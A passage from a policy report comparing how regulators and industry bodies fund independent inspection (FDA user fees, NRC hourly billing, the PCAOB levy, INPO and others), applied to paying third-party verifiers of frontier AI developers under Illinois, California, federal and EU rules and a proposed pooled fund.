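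4. The FDA must also spend a minimum amount of ordinary public money on the same work, which stops Congress from replacing all of it with fees.

Companies keep paying because they can't sell a new drug in the US without the FDA's approval.

The 2025 share below is derived from the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. The other figures come from *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a study by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

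| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewing drugs and biological products | 1,277 (1992) | 2,346 (2000) |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) |
| Fees as a share of review spending | 7% (1993) | 77% (2025) |
| Staff on the FDA's other work | 7,736 (1992) | 6,571 (2000) |

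The extra reviewers probably explain much of the gain in speed. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications and found that every 100 additional staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months. That rate can't hold for the whole increase, because 1,069 more staff would then have cut 35 months from a 27-month process. They also found that the amount of funding mattered much more than its source. Congress could therefore have achieved the same speed with tax money, if it had been willing to spend it.

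Some of the apparent progress came from how the FDA counted. It could meet a deadline by sending a letter that promised approval once the company fixed certain problems, and the application then went through another round of review. The share of standard applications approved in the first round fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001. The rate has since recovered. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* gives preliminary first-round approval rates of 68% for standard applications filed in 2024 and 76% for priority ones.

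The fees also drew public money away from work that drug companies didn't pay for. The FDA couldn't calculate its exact spending on drug reviews until the end of the year, so it spent extra to be sure of reaching the legal minimum. It also had to cover about $250 million in pay rises that Congress didn't fund between 1994 and 2001. Staff on other work, such as food safety and medical devices, fell by 15%, and the FDA inspected fewer device manufacturers. Before 2002, it couldn't use the fees for some of the safety monitoring it wanted to do after drugs were approved.

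### Do the deadlines make drugs less safe?

The FDA originally promised to review 90% of standard applications within 12 months, and later within 10. For priority drugs, which it expects to be much better than existing treatments, the deadline is six months. No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, but the industry could refuse to renew the deal if the FDA kept missing them.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of the other 226. Those percentages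 represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with more years of data and found strong evidence that deadlines changed the timing of decisions. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the deadlines. Once a deadline had passed, the FDA had less reason to hurry because the drug could no longer count towards its target.

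The odds of a severe new warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. These figures are adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status and the number of earlier treatments.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. Using their own data and controls, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had answered the 2008 study as an FDA economist, and the FDA had a stake in the result, but the criticism could still be right. Difficult drugs might take longer to review and cause more problems afterwards.

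GAO's comparison of drug withdrawals is also inconclusive. The share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 1.56% of those approved in 1993–96 to 5.34% of those approved in 1997–2000. The rise was much smaller between the eight years before the law and the eight years after it, from 3.10% to 3.47%. The FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to draw conclusions from the shorter periods.

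The evidence that deadlines bunch decisions together is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they make drugs less safe. Even if the safety effect is real, patients may have gained more from getting useful drugs a year earlier than they lost. The risk also comes from the deadlines rather than the fees, and a law could require fees without deadlines.

### How the industry bargains over its fees

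The current law expires in September 2027. Minutes of a negotiating session in March list eight officials and seven industry representatives, including people from Bayer, Vertex and Alkermes (FDA, 2026). Patient and consumer groups had separate consultations. In May, the FDA held a half-hour meeting to tell them that the negotiations were over (FDA, 2026).

The drug industry won at least one large concession. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported that the FDA had wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that first tested a drug in people overseas. The negotiators replaced it with a discount of about $2 million for companies that ran those first trials in the US.

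The draft agreement also responds sensibly to deadline pressure. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the FDA could extend a deadline once, by three months, to resolve problems it finds when inspecting a factory.

The industry association BIO (2026) points out that the FDA loses its authority to collect the fees if Congress doesn't renew the law in time. At the end of the 2025 financial year, the agency had $414 million in reserve, less than four months of fee spending. No single company can threaten the FDA's budget, but the industry as a whole has a strong position when the law comes up for renewal every five years, because the FDA can't easily do without the money.

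### Nuclear reviews billed by the hour

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Congress sets its budget, which is $971.5 million for 2026, and the NRC has to recover most of that from the companies it regulates. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) reports a proposed split of $630.3 million from annual fees and $189.4 million from charges for particular services, which together would cover 84% of the budget. Operators pay because they need a licence to run a reactor. They can't cut the NRC's budget by withholding money, but they can lobby Congress to cut it.

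Existing plants pay most of the annual fees, while a company with a new design pays for reviewers' time by the hour. The NRC doesn't bill for introductory meetings, but it must charge once the discussion becomes technical. This may discourage a start-up from asking questions early, when the answers would be most useful. Hourly billing also disadvantages unusual designs more than the FDA's flat fee does, because reviewers need more time to understand them.

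The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which supports advanced reactors, argued that the first applicant also pays to train the regulator's staff, which can then help its competitors. It recommended that Congress reconsider who pays, because the public also benefits from safer and cleaner energy. AI safety research has the same problem, since competitors and the public can benefit from it without paying.

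Congress responded with section 201 of the *ADVANCE Act of 2024*, and since October 2025 companies with advanced reactor designs have paid a reduced rate for certain work. In 2026 they pay $154 an hour instead of $337, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Finalizes FY 2025 Fee Rule with Significant Break* (2025) gives the example of a review that costs just over $4 million at the reduced rate instead of about $9 million. Taxpayers cover the difference. For companies that haven't yet applied for a licence, the discount ends in September 2030, according to Power Magazine.

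The terms of a fee discount can affect what companies apply for. The Breakthrough Institute's *Implementing the ADVANCE Act* criticised the NRC's proposed rule for leaving some kinds of work out of the discount, such as certifying a design before anyone has chosen a site. It warned that developers might seek approvals in the wrong order to get the lower rate. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) also set fixed caps on many fees, which should help companies that worry more about unpredictable fees than high ones.

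It is hard to tell how many designs the fees have prevented. NuScale, the first company to get a small modular reactor design certified, said it had spent about $500 million preparing its application. Saving $5 million would barely have affected a project of that size, but it might matter a lot to a start-up with $20 million.

### A levy for the auditors' overseer

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audits. The PCAOB regulates audit firms but gets most of its money from the companies they audit.

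The board proposes a budget each year, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve both the budget and the fee. Companies whose market value averages more than $75 million pay in proportion to that value, and securities brokers pay a separate share. If the companies together owed $300 million and were worth $60 trillion, each would pay $5 for every $1 million of its value. A company worth $1.5 trillion would owe $7.5 million, and one worth $200 million would owe $1,000.

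Kalkar and colleagues note that the board can take legal action against companies that don't pay. It also has a simpler way to enforce payment, because an auditor generally can't sign off the accounts of a company that is behind on its fee. Listed companies need signed accounts, so even those that dislike the board have a good reason to pay.

Some evidence suggests that the inspections make auditors stricter. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors whose governments let the PCAOB inspect them were more likely to warn that a struggling client might not survive than those whose governments didn't. Inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46% the year before.

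The levy didn't prevent capture through hiring, which doesn't require influence over the PCAOB's budget. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired several people from the PCAOB by offering them better jobs, and some KPMG staff used confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

The board is also vulnerable to politicians. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped that provision after its parliamentarian advised that it broke the rules for budget bills. The SEC's new leadership then replaced the board's chair and approved a 2026 budget of about $362 million, roughly 9% less than the year before. A compulsory fee protects an overseer from those who pay it, but the SEC can still cut the board's budget or dismiss its members.

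### Reviews that a regulator orders and the firm pays for

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a review of a bank or other financial firm by a "skilled person", usually a consultancy, accounting firm or law firm. The FCA decides what the review should cover, and either appoints the reviewer or approves one the firm chooses. The firm pays in both cases. The reviewer reports to the FCA, and the firm can't use confidentiality to keep the findings from the regulator.

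This lets a regulator with a small staff buy expertise for an unusual problem without raising everyone's fees. The firm keeps paying because the FCA can penalise it or restrict its business. But a reviewer chosen by the firm may hope for other work from the industry. The power also helps only if the regulator already suspects something is wrong.

Reviews that firms pay for can also be difficult to publish. Royal Bank of Scotland paid for a review of how it had treated struggling small businesses, and the consultancy Promontory gave the FCA its report in 2016. The main obstacle to publication was the FCA rather than the bank. The FCA published only a summary, and a parliamentary committee released the full report in 2018.

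### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within nine months of the accident at Three Mile Island. They pay dues to INPO and supply some of its inspectors. INPO visits each plant about every two years, gives it a private score, and discusses the results with the chief executives of the other companies.

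Nuclear operators have unusually strong reasons to pay for INPO. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Under US law, each company can owe more than $150 million per reactor towards the damage from an accident at another company's plant. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and uses INPO's scores in setting premiums. A company that left would probably lose much more than it saved in dues.

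INPO works best when the NRC backs it. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's private criticism had much more force once the shutdown had stopped the plant from earning money. INPO sent the company's board a damning assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left.

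American reactors became more reliable after 1979, but INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because NRC rules changed and equipment improved during the same period. INPO and the NRC also both missed several years of corrosion at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

### Research that both sides will accept

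The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies the health effects of air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's motor manufacturers share its core costs. One committee chooses and oversees the research, a separate committee reviews the results, and the sponsors don't sit on either.

Its best-known project tested this independence. Two large studies in the 1990s had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, and industry groups demanded access to the data. The institute recruited a new team to repeat the analysis. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings, which supported stricter rules for some of the companies funding the institute.

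Manufacturers have kept paying partly because half the money is public, which makes the results more credible. Research they financed alone would persuade few regulators. An unfavourable result also harms each company no more than it harms its competitors. But the arrangement depends on both sponsors, and either is free to withdraw.

### Contracts that bind voluntary payers

More than 1,100 people died when the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013. Clothing brands and trade unions then signed an agreement to inspect the brands' supplier factories. This agreement was the forerunner of today's International Accord. Each brand paid according to how much it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. Inspectors had visited more than 1,000 factories by late 2014, and brands had to stop buying from any that refused to make repairs.

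Joining the Accord was voluntary, but a brand that joined accepted binding arbitration. Unions took two brands to arbitration, and one of them agreed in 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly for factory repairs. Brands signed because the public was angry after the disaster, and the contract made it expensive to back out when that anger faded. Walmart and Gap refused to accept the same legal liability and helped to set up a weaker scheme, so the Accord didn't cover factories that supplied only them. The Accord also depends on brands agreeing to sign again when each agreement expires.

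Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals over posts on Facebook and Instagram, through an irrevocable trust. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the trust initially received $130 million to cover six years, or about $22 million a year. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, and a contract can't end early without the trustees' consent.

Meta therefore can't take back the money after a decision it dislikes. But it can decline to add more, and Kalkar and colleagues say the board relies entirely on the company to refill the trust. Meta has probably kept funding the board because closing it would be embarrassing and $22 million a year is a tiny cost for the company. Meta also limited the board's power from the start by making its rulings on individual posts binding but its advice on general policies optional. When Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in January 2025,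 the board could only criticise the change as hasty.

### Insurers who pay for tests

Underwriters Laboratories began in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who were losing money because of badly made electrical equipment. As the laboratory grew, its income came from manufacturers, who paid it to inspect their products because they wanted its safety mark. But the mark had little value unless insurers, shops and local officials trusted it.

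Car insurers still fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety because fewer injuries mean fewer claims. The institute usually buys cars from ordinary dealers and crashes them, so manufacturers can't prepare a special model or refuse to take part. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury cars tested did well, and manufacturers changed their designs to improve their scores.

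An AI insurer could do something similar with products that anyone can buy, though it would have little reason to pay for tests of disasters that its policies exclude.

### What each design tends to produce

The entries below are judgements from these cases, not measurements on a common scale.

| Arrangement | Speed | Strictness | Independence | Stability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA fees | Much faster reviews | Effect of deadlines disputed | Industry negotiates the goals | Strong, but needs renewal every five years | All new drugs; less money for other work |
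| NRC fees | No clear effect; hourly bills may delay early questions | Can refuse a licence | Congress sets the budget | Strong | All civilian reactors |
| PCAOB levy | Inspections every one to three years | Some evidence of stricter audits | Audit firms aren't the main payers | Safe from payers, exposed to politicians | Auditors of listed companies and brokers |
| Skilled-person review | Quick to order | Depends on the regulator's instructions | Firm may choose, with approval | One case at a time | Firms already under suspicion |
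| INPO | Visits about every two years | Strong peer pressure, but private | Operators run it | More than 45 years | All US nuclear plants |
| Health Effects Institute | Slow, careful research | Has confirmed findings costly to its payers | Separate committees | Needs both sponsors | Air pollution |
| International Accord | Over 1,000 factories in about 18 months | Can require repairs | Brands share control with unions | Needs new signatures | Signatories' suppliers |
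| Oversight Board trust | Few cases | Binding only on individual posts | Trust protects members | Needs more money from Meta | Subjects Meta allows |
| Insurer-funded tests | Can add tests without manufacturers' consent | Strict about insured losses | Payers gain from accuracy | Lasts while claims are costly | Products testers can buy |

Compulsory fees have the best record on stability and coverage, but they don't make an inspector strict. The FDA, NRC and PCAOB all rely on legal powers, and the fees only help them use those powers. An AI evaluator funded by a levy would also need a right of access to models, which UK AISI still lacks.

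The voluntary bodies lasted when the companies funding them would have faced consequences for leaving. Nuclear operators could lose their insurance, and clothing brands could face arbitration. AI developers have a weaker version of the nuclear operators' motive, since an accident at one company could bring stricter rules for all. But no developer has to pay for damage caused by a rival's model, so developers have less reason to insist that a careless rival improve.

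A levy on AI developers would also have far fewer payers than the PCAOB's. If six companies shared the cost in proportion to their value, the largest might pay a third or more of the total. It couldn't legally withhold the money, but legislators might take its complaints about the size of the levy seriously. Combining the levy with public money, as the FDA does with its user fees, would reduce that influence, provided the public share didn't shrink as the levy grew.

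## Payment rules in AI verification laws and proposals

Illinois and California have payment rules in their AI verification laws that let a developer pay the organisation that checks it. They rely on conflict-of-interest rules to keep auditors honest, instead of a levy like the one that funds the PCAOB. Kalkar and colleagues list five state laws on independent verification passed in 2026.

| Law | Must a developer hire a verifier? | Who chooses it | Who pays |
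|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer may pay, but not by result |
| California SB 813 | No | The company, if it wants an assessment | The company may pay market rates, but not by result |
| California AB 1405 | No | The company, from registered auditors | The company may pay; auditors pay registration fees |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No, a voluntary pilot | The state approves up to five verifiers | No rule in the state's summary |
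| Virginia HB 797 | No, only a study | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### Illinois requires an audit

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require an annual outside audit. The governor signed the law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on 6 July 2026. It requires the audit for any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

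The act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the payment or its size depend on the audit's result. The developer still picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and can pick someone else the next year, so an auditor that writes a critical report could lose the next year's fee.

The act doesn't define "financial interest", which matters for several existing evaluators. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so Goodfire presumably couldn't audit Anthropic. Accenture, which sells services built on Anthropic's model, is harder to classify, but it could do the audit if only shares and loans count. The rule also doesn't seem to cover investors who own parts of both an auditor and a developer. The act allows payment but doesn't require it, so a donor-funded group like METR could do an audit for free.

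The audit is also narrow. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks, which mainly requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer writes the framework itself. The act lists ten topics that the framework must cover but sets no maximum level of risk for a model, so a developer could pass by carefully following a weak framework.

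Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises. It must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days, and must describe and justify any redactions. It also sends the redacted copy to the state. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that a leading developer releases a model about every two months on average, so a developer might release six models between audits.

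### California regulates the auditors

California has set rules for AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. The final text of the first law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but must report each year any funding changes that affect its independence. Senator McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary.

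The companion law goes further by covering every auditor who checks a company's compliance with state AI law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 2029, auditors must register before selling these audits. They can't review systems they helped build, or assign anyone who worked for the client on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months.

Legislators weakened one of the rules about jobs before passing the law. An earlier version barred an auditor from working for the client until 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they take part in the audit, so they could accept an offer the day after it ends. The KPMG case shows that a company can influence its overseers by hiring them, whoever pays for the inspections.

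Registration could be expensive for small evaluators. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If fees covered the full cost, each auditor would pay $200,000 to $400,000 a year with 25 registered, or $25,000 to $50,000 with 200. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover it, so the state could use tax money to keep small evaluators in the market.

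Legislators also removed a strong incentive for developers to get certified. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version gave a certified developer a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which an injured person would have had to overcome in court. If a developer faced a $200 million claim and certification cut its chance of losing from 40% to 20%, the certificate would be worth $40 million to it. That would create a lot of demand for audits, but it would also give developers a strong reason to find a lenient auditor. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it.

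Connecticut still offers a reward of this kind. Companies that pass verification in its pilot can get what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) summarises the pilot in one sentence. An earlier version of the pilot was meant to test whether third parties could check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). If companies pay their own verifiers, the pilot's evaluators should also check whether companies moved towards the most lenient of the five verifiers.

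### Federal proposals

Congress hadn't passed any of the main federal proposals by early December 2026. Kalkar and colleagues describe two that rely on IVOs. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would have CAISI-licensed IVOs audit leading models twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department.

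The June draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, because a nonprofit with a $5 million budget couldn't survive a billion-dollar claim and might refuse the work. But the threat of lawsuits is one of the main reasons company auditors are strict with large clients. If developers could also choose their IVO, IVOs would have the same reason to please clients as company auditors do, with much less legal risk.

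Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three newer proposals. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so auditors would probably have to assess developers against the developers' own commitments, as in Illinois. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

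The MONITOR Act's approach would suit a user fee like the FDA's, because a developer that needs approval has a strong reason to pay for a quick review. Such a fee could also bring the FDA's problems with deadlines. Unless Congress added a fee, government evaluators would normally depend on annual appropriations.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit could continue alongside them. Illinois also lets developers comply by following a federal regime if the state finds that its rules are at least substantially equivalent and include independent audits. A federal law with a better way of choosing auditors could therefore replace the state's arrangement without Illinois amending its act.

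### Who pays under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most of the cost of verification on the company that supplies the AI system. For many high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the supplier checks its own compliance. Where the law requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, the supplier pays the fee and can usually choose which one to hire. Notified bodies must take small companies' needs into account and reduce their fees in proportion to company size.

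Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate those models at their own expense. The European Commission can also evaluate them itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and in either case it pays from the EU budget.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms pay a levy for their own supervision, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Revenue would be a better basis for a levy on AI developers, because a levy with this cap would collect nothing from a company that made a loss, however large or risky its models were.

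### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues set out the fullest plan for separating the payment of IVOs from the choice of IVO. A law would require companies to pay in advance into a fund. An administrator would collect the money and pay the IVOs. The administrator would be part of the body that designates IVOs but be governed separately, and neither companies nor IVOs would help run it. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB.

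The fund would have five accounts. Kalkar and colleagues give no figures, so the amounts below are illustrative and assume a fund of $40 million a year.

| Account | What it pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Evaluations that the fund assigns to IVOs | $20m |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, incident response and second opinions | $8m |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Reusable methods, training and tests of evaluators' skill | $6m |
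| Public reporting | Combined findings from many evaluations | $2m |
| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, appeals and financial audits | $4m |

The reserve may be the most valuable of these, because neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat test. In the Gujarat experiment, surprise re-inspections were part of the package that made auditors more honest, and the state later left them out. A separate account would make repeat tests harder to cut without anyone noticing. The account for shared methods would give evaluation software funding that doesn't depend on a donor's interest.

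Funding for core verification has to cover computing as well as salaries. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided for free. The three investigators' six days at OpenAI cost about $29,000 in staff time, by the estimate given earlier. A fund that paid only for staff would cover the smaller expense and leave investigators dependent on the developer for computing.

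### Three developers and one evaluator

Suppose three developers share the $40 million cost. The fund expects to carry out ten evaluations, averaging $2 million each. Kalkar and colleagues want fees to reflect the expected workload and follow a sliding scale based on company size, but they don't give a formula. The table compares three possible formulas.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Evaluations | Fee by workload | Half by workload, half by revenue | Fee by revenue |
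|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $54bn | 5 | $20.0m | $28.0m | $36.0m |
| Medium | $5bn | 3 | $12.0m | $7.7m | $3.3m |
| Small | $1bn | 2 | $8.0m | $4.3m | $0.7m |

A fee based only on workload would take 0.8% of the small developer's revenue and less than 0.04% of the large one's. A fee based only on revenue would take the same share from each, but the large developer would supply 90% of the money, and the fund would lose most of its income if that company went bankrupt. The mixed formula seems like a reasonable compromise, although the large developer would still pay 70% of the total.

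If the small developer were about to release a coding agent, the fund would have to find someone to test whether the agent could carry out cyberattacks.

1. Five IVOs apply. Each submits a plan with its methods, the evidence it needs and a price.
2. An allocation committee, whose members have fixed terms and must disclose conflicts, rejects one IVO that isn't designated for cybersecurity work and another that owns shares in the developer.
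3. The committee checks the other three for expertise, staffing and security. One can't protect the model's weights. The remaining two have bid $1.8 million and $2.1 million.
4. The cheaper IVO did the developer's last two evaluations, so the committee follows a published rotation rule and chooses the other. The developer can object if it documents a conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications, but not because it expects a harsh report.
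5. The administrator pays $0.6 million when the IVO has collected its data, $0.8 million when it delivers evidence that others can inspect, and $0.7 million for the final assessment.

The IVO receives $2.1 million regardless of how many flaws it finds. Kalkar and colleagues rule out extra pay for finding more failures because it might encourage the IVO to exaggerate. They also suggest that the administrator shouldn't see the findings, since they might affect who gets the next job.

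The IVO would still want future work, but it would get that work from the committee rather than the developer. Kalkar and colleagues want the committee to consider independent reviews of an IVO's past evaluations when choosing one, which gives the IVO a reason to be accurate. However, the committee could favour IVOs because of their politics or personal connections.

A bigger practical problem is how much governments would have to build. The plan needs a designation body, an administrator, bodies to certify evaluators and validate methods, and an arbitrator for disputes over access. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of these don't exist or have no mandate for this work. This is a lot to set up for three developers, or even ten. It makes more sense if, as they propose, the fund also covers companies that use AI in schools, hiring or medicine.

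### Rival arrangements

Brundage and colleagues want an industry of private auditors, partly because governments may lack the expertise and speed to do all the auditing. They propose grading audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, roughly the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At level 4, which isn't feasible yet, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for leading developers.

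Publishing the level would make some shopping visible, because a developer couldn't present a shallow review as a deep one, but it wouldn't reveal whether an auditor had been lenient within a level. Brundage and colleagues don't defend having developers pay as the ideal, and they say alternatives should be "urgently explored". Their independence rules are therefore better understood as a way to improve audits while governments work out how else to pay for them.

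Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators, and require companies to buy services from one of them. Competition would give the regulators a reason to find cheaper and better ways to reach those outcomes. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, supports a voluntary version. In Fathom's announcement of the Connecticut law, Hadfield describes companies choosing verification for its benefits.

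To deter companies from shopping for lenient regulators, the proposal would let the government revoke a regulator's licence when its clients miss the required outcomes. This could work for frequent harms, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, but it would work badly for catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lenient regulator's clients have a 2% chance. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years is about 90% under the strict regulator and 82% under the lenient one. The government couldn't tell the two regulators apart by results and would have to inspect their work instead.

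Under the SAFE AI Act's approach, government evaluators would work inside companies. Developers couldn't choose or dismiss these evaluators, so they couldn't shop for favorable ones. Placing ten evaluators at each of six developers would cost about $21 million a year, at $350,000 per person. The US government can afford that, but it is three-quarters of the budget requested for CAISI in 2027. The government would also have to recruit 60 specialists on public salaries.

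With insurance, the insurer hires the tester and loses money if the tester is wrong. A developer could shop for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay the claims. This is an advantage for ordinary losses, but not for disasters that far exceed the policy limit.

The entries in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Arrangement | Forum-shopping | Shortage of evaluators | Cost to small firms | Political control |
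|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Developer can't choose | Needs several groups in each speciality | Depends on the fee formula | Through appointments and budgets |
| Developer-paid audits with independence rules | Still possible | Large developers can outbid others | Full price unless exempt | Low |
| Competing licensed verifiers | Likely where outcomes are rare | Profits may attract new firms | Competition may lower prices | Through licences |
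| Government evaluators | None | Public pay makes hiring hard | Taxpayers may cover it | High |
| Insurance | Possible, but lenient insurers pay claims | Insurers need the same experts | High for firms without a record | Low |

The severity of the shortage depends on what the law covers. If six developers each need two assessments a year in each of three specialities (biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control), that makes 36 evaluations a year. If each takes five people two months, 30 full-time evaluators could do them all. That number is manageable, but the evaluators might work for only one or two groups per speciality, leaving an allocation committee little choice. Extending the law to 1,000 business applications, at two months of one person's time each, would require another 167 people.

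A law could also combine these arrangements. For example, developers could keep paying auditors they choose for routine work, while a small pooled fund pays for surprise re-tests by someone else. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents rated IVOs combined with other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms.

### Who pays for the campaigns over these rules

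Some organisations that shape verification laws have a stake in the result. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source, meaning the group that proposed it. Fathom also ran the survey in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. People who had just heard the idea described probably didn't have firm views, so the survey is weak evidence of public demand.

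Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic funder that also makes investments, wrote in support of both California bills. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. Developers' preferences are harder to predict, because they may want a federal law that replaces state laws.

Anthropic circulated a draft bill of this kind in Congress, and it leaked. According to Mowshowitz, it reworked the FRONTIER Act, making some provisions tougher and others softer. It would have overridden so much state law that he thought it wasn't clearly better than passing no bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government could have acted only if an evaluation found an "imminent" catastrophic risk that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage.

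Illinois uses almost the same numbers to define catastrophic risk, but it uses them to decide which risks a developer must manage, whereas Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government may step in. Under a law like Anthropic's draft, even if an evaluator with fully independent funding reported a serious danger, the government might still have to wait until the danger was imminent. Dario Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

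Much larger sums go into elections. Political action committees (PACs) raise money to influence elections, and super PACs can accept unlimited donations. The figures below come from *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), which draws partly on Federal Election Commission filings.

| Committee | Position | Money reported by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
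| Leading the Future and affiliates | Against most AI regulation | $28.4m spent and over $20m in hand |
| Guardrails Alliance | For AI safety rules | $1.65m in new donations; $1.2m spent against candidates backed by Leading the Future |
| Tomorrow Together | For AI safety rules | $4m in announced spending |
| Public First | For AI safety rules; backed by Anthropic | $3m in its latest gift to a group supporting Scott Wiener |

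Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its spending and remaining cash add up to about half of that. Part of the difference is a $25 million donation that Brockman withdrew after complaints from OpenAI staff, and some of the rest may have been pledges that were never paid. The committee reported no new donations in the third quarter.

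Hashim and Irwin conclude that the safety side is willing to outspend it. The table doesn't establish that, because the spending it lists for the three safety committees totals $8.2 million. Anthropic has also committed $40 million to Public First Action, which makes the claim more plausible. Transformer, which published the article, says its own reporting helped cause the backlash at OpenAI, so it was involved in the events it covers.

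The campaigns matter for payment rules mainly because of pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. Leading the Future supported blocking state AI laws without an equivalent federal standard to replace them, which could have cancelled Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place. AI companies, their investors and their employees have financed both sides, so neither is independent of the industry.

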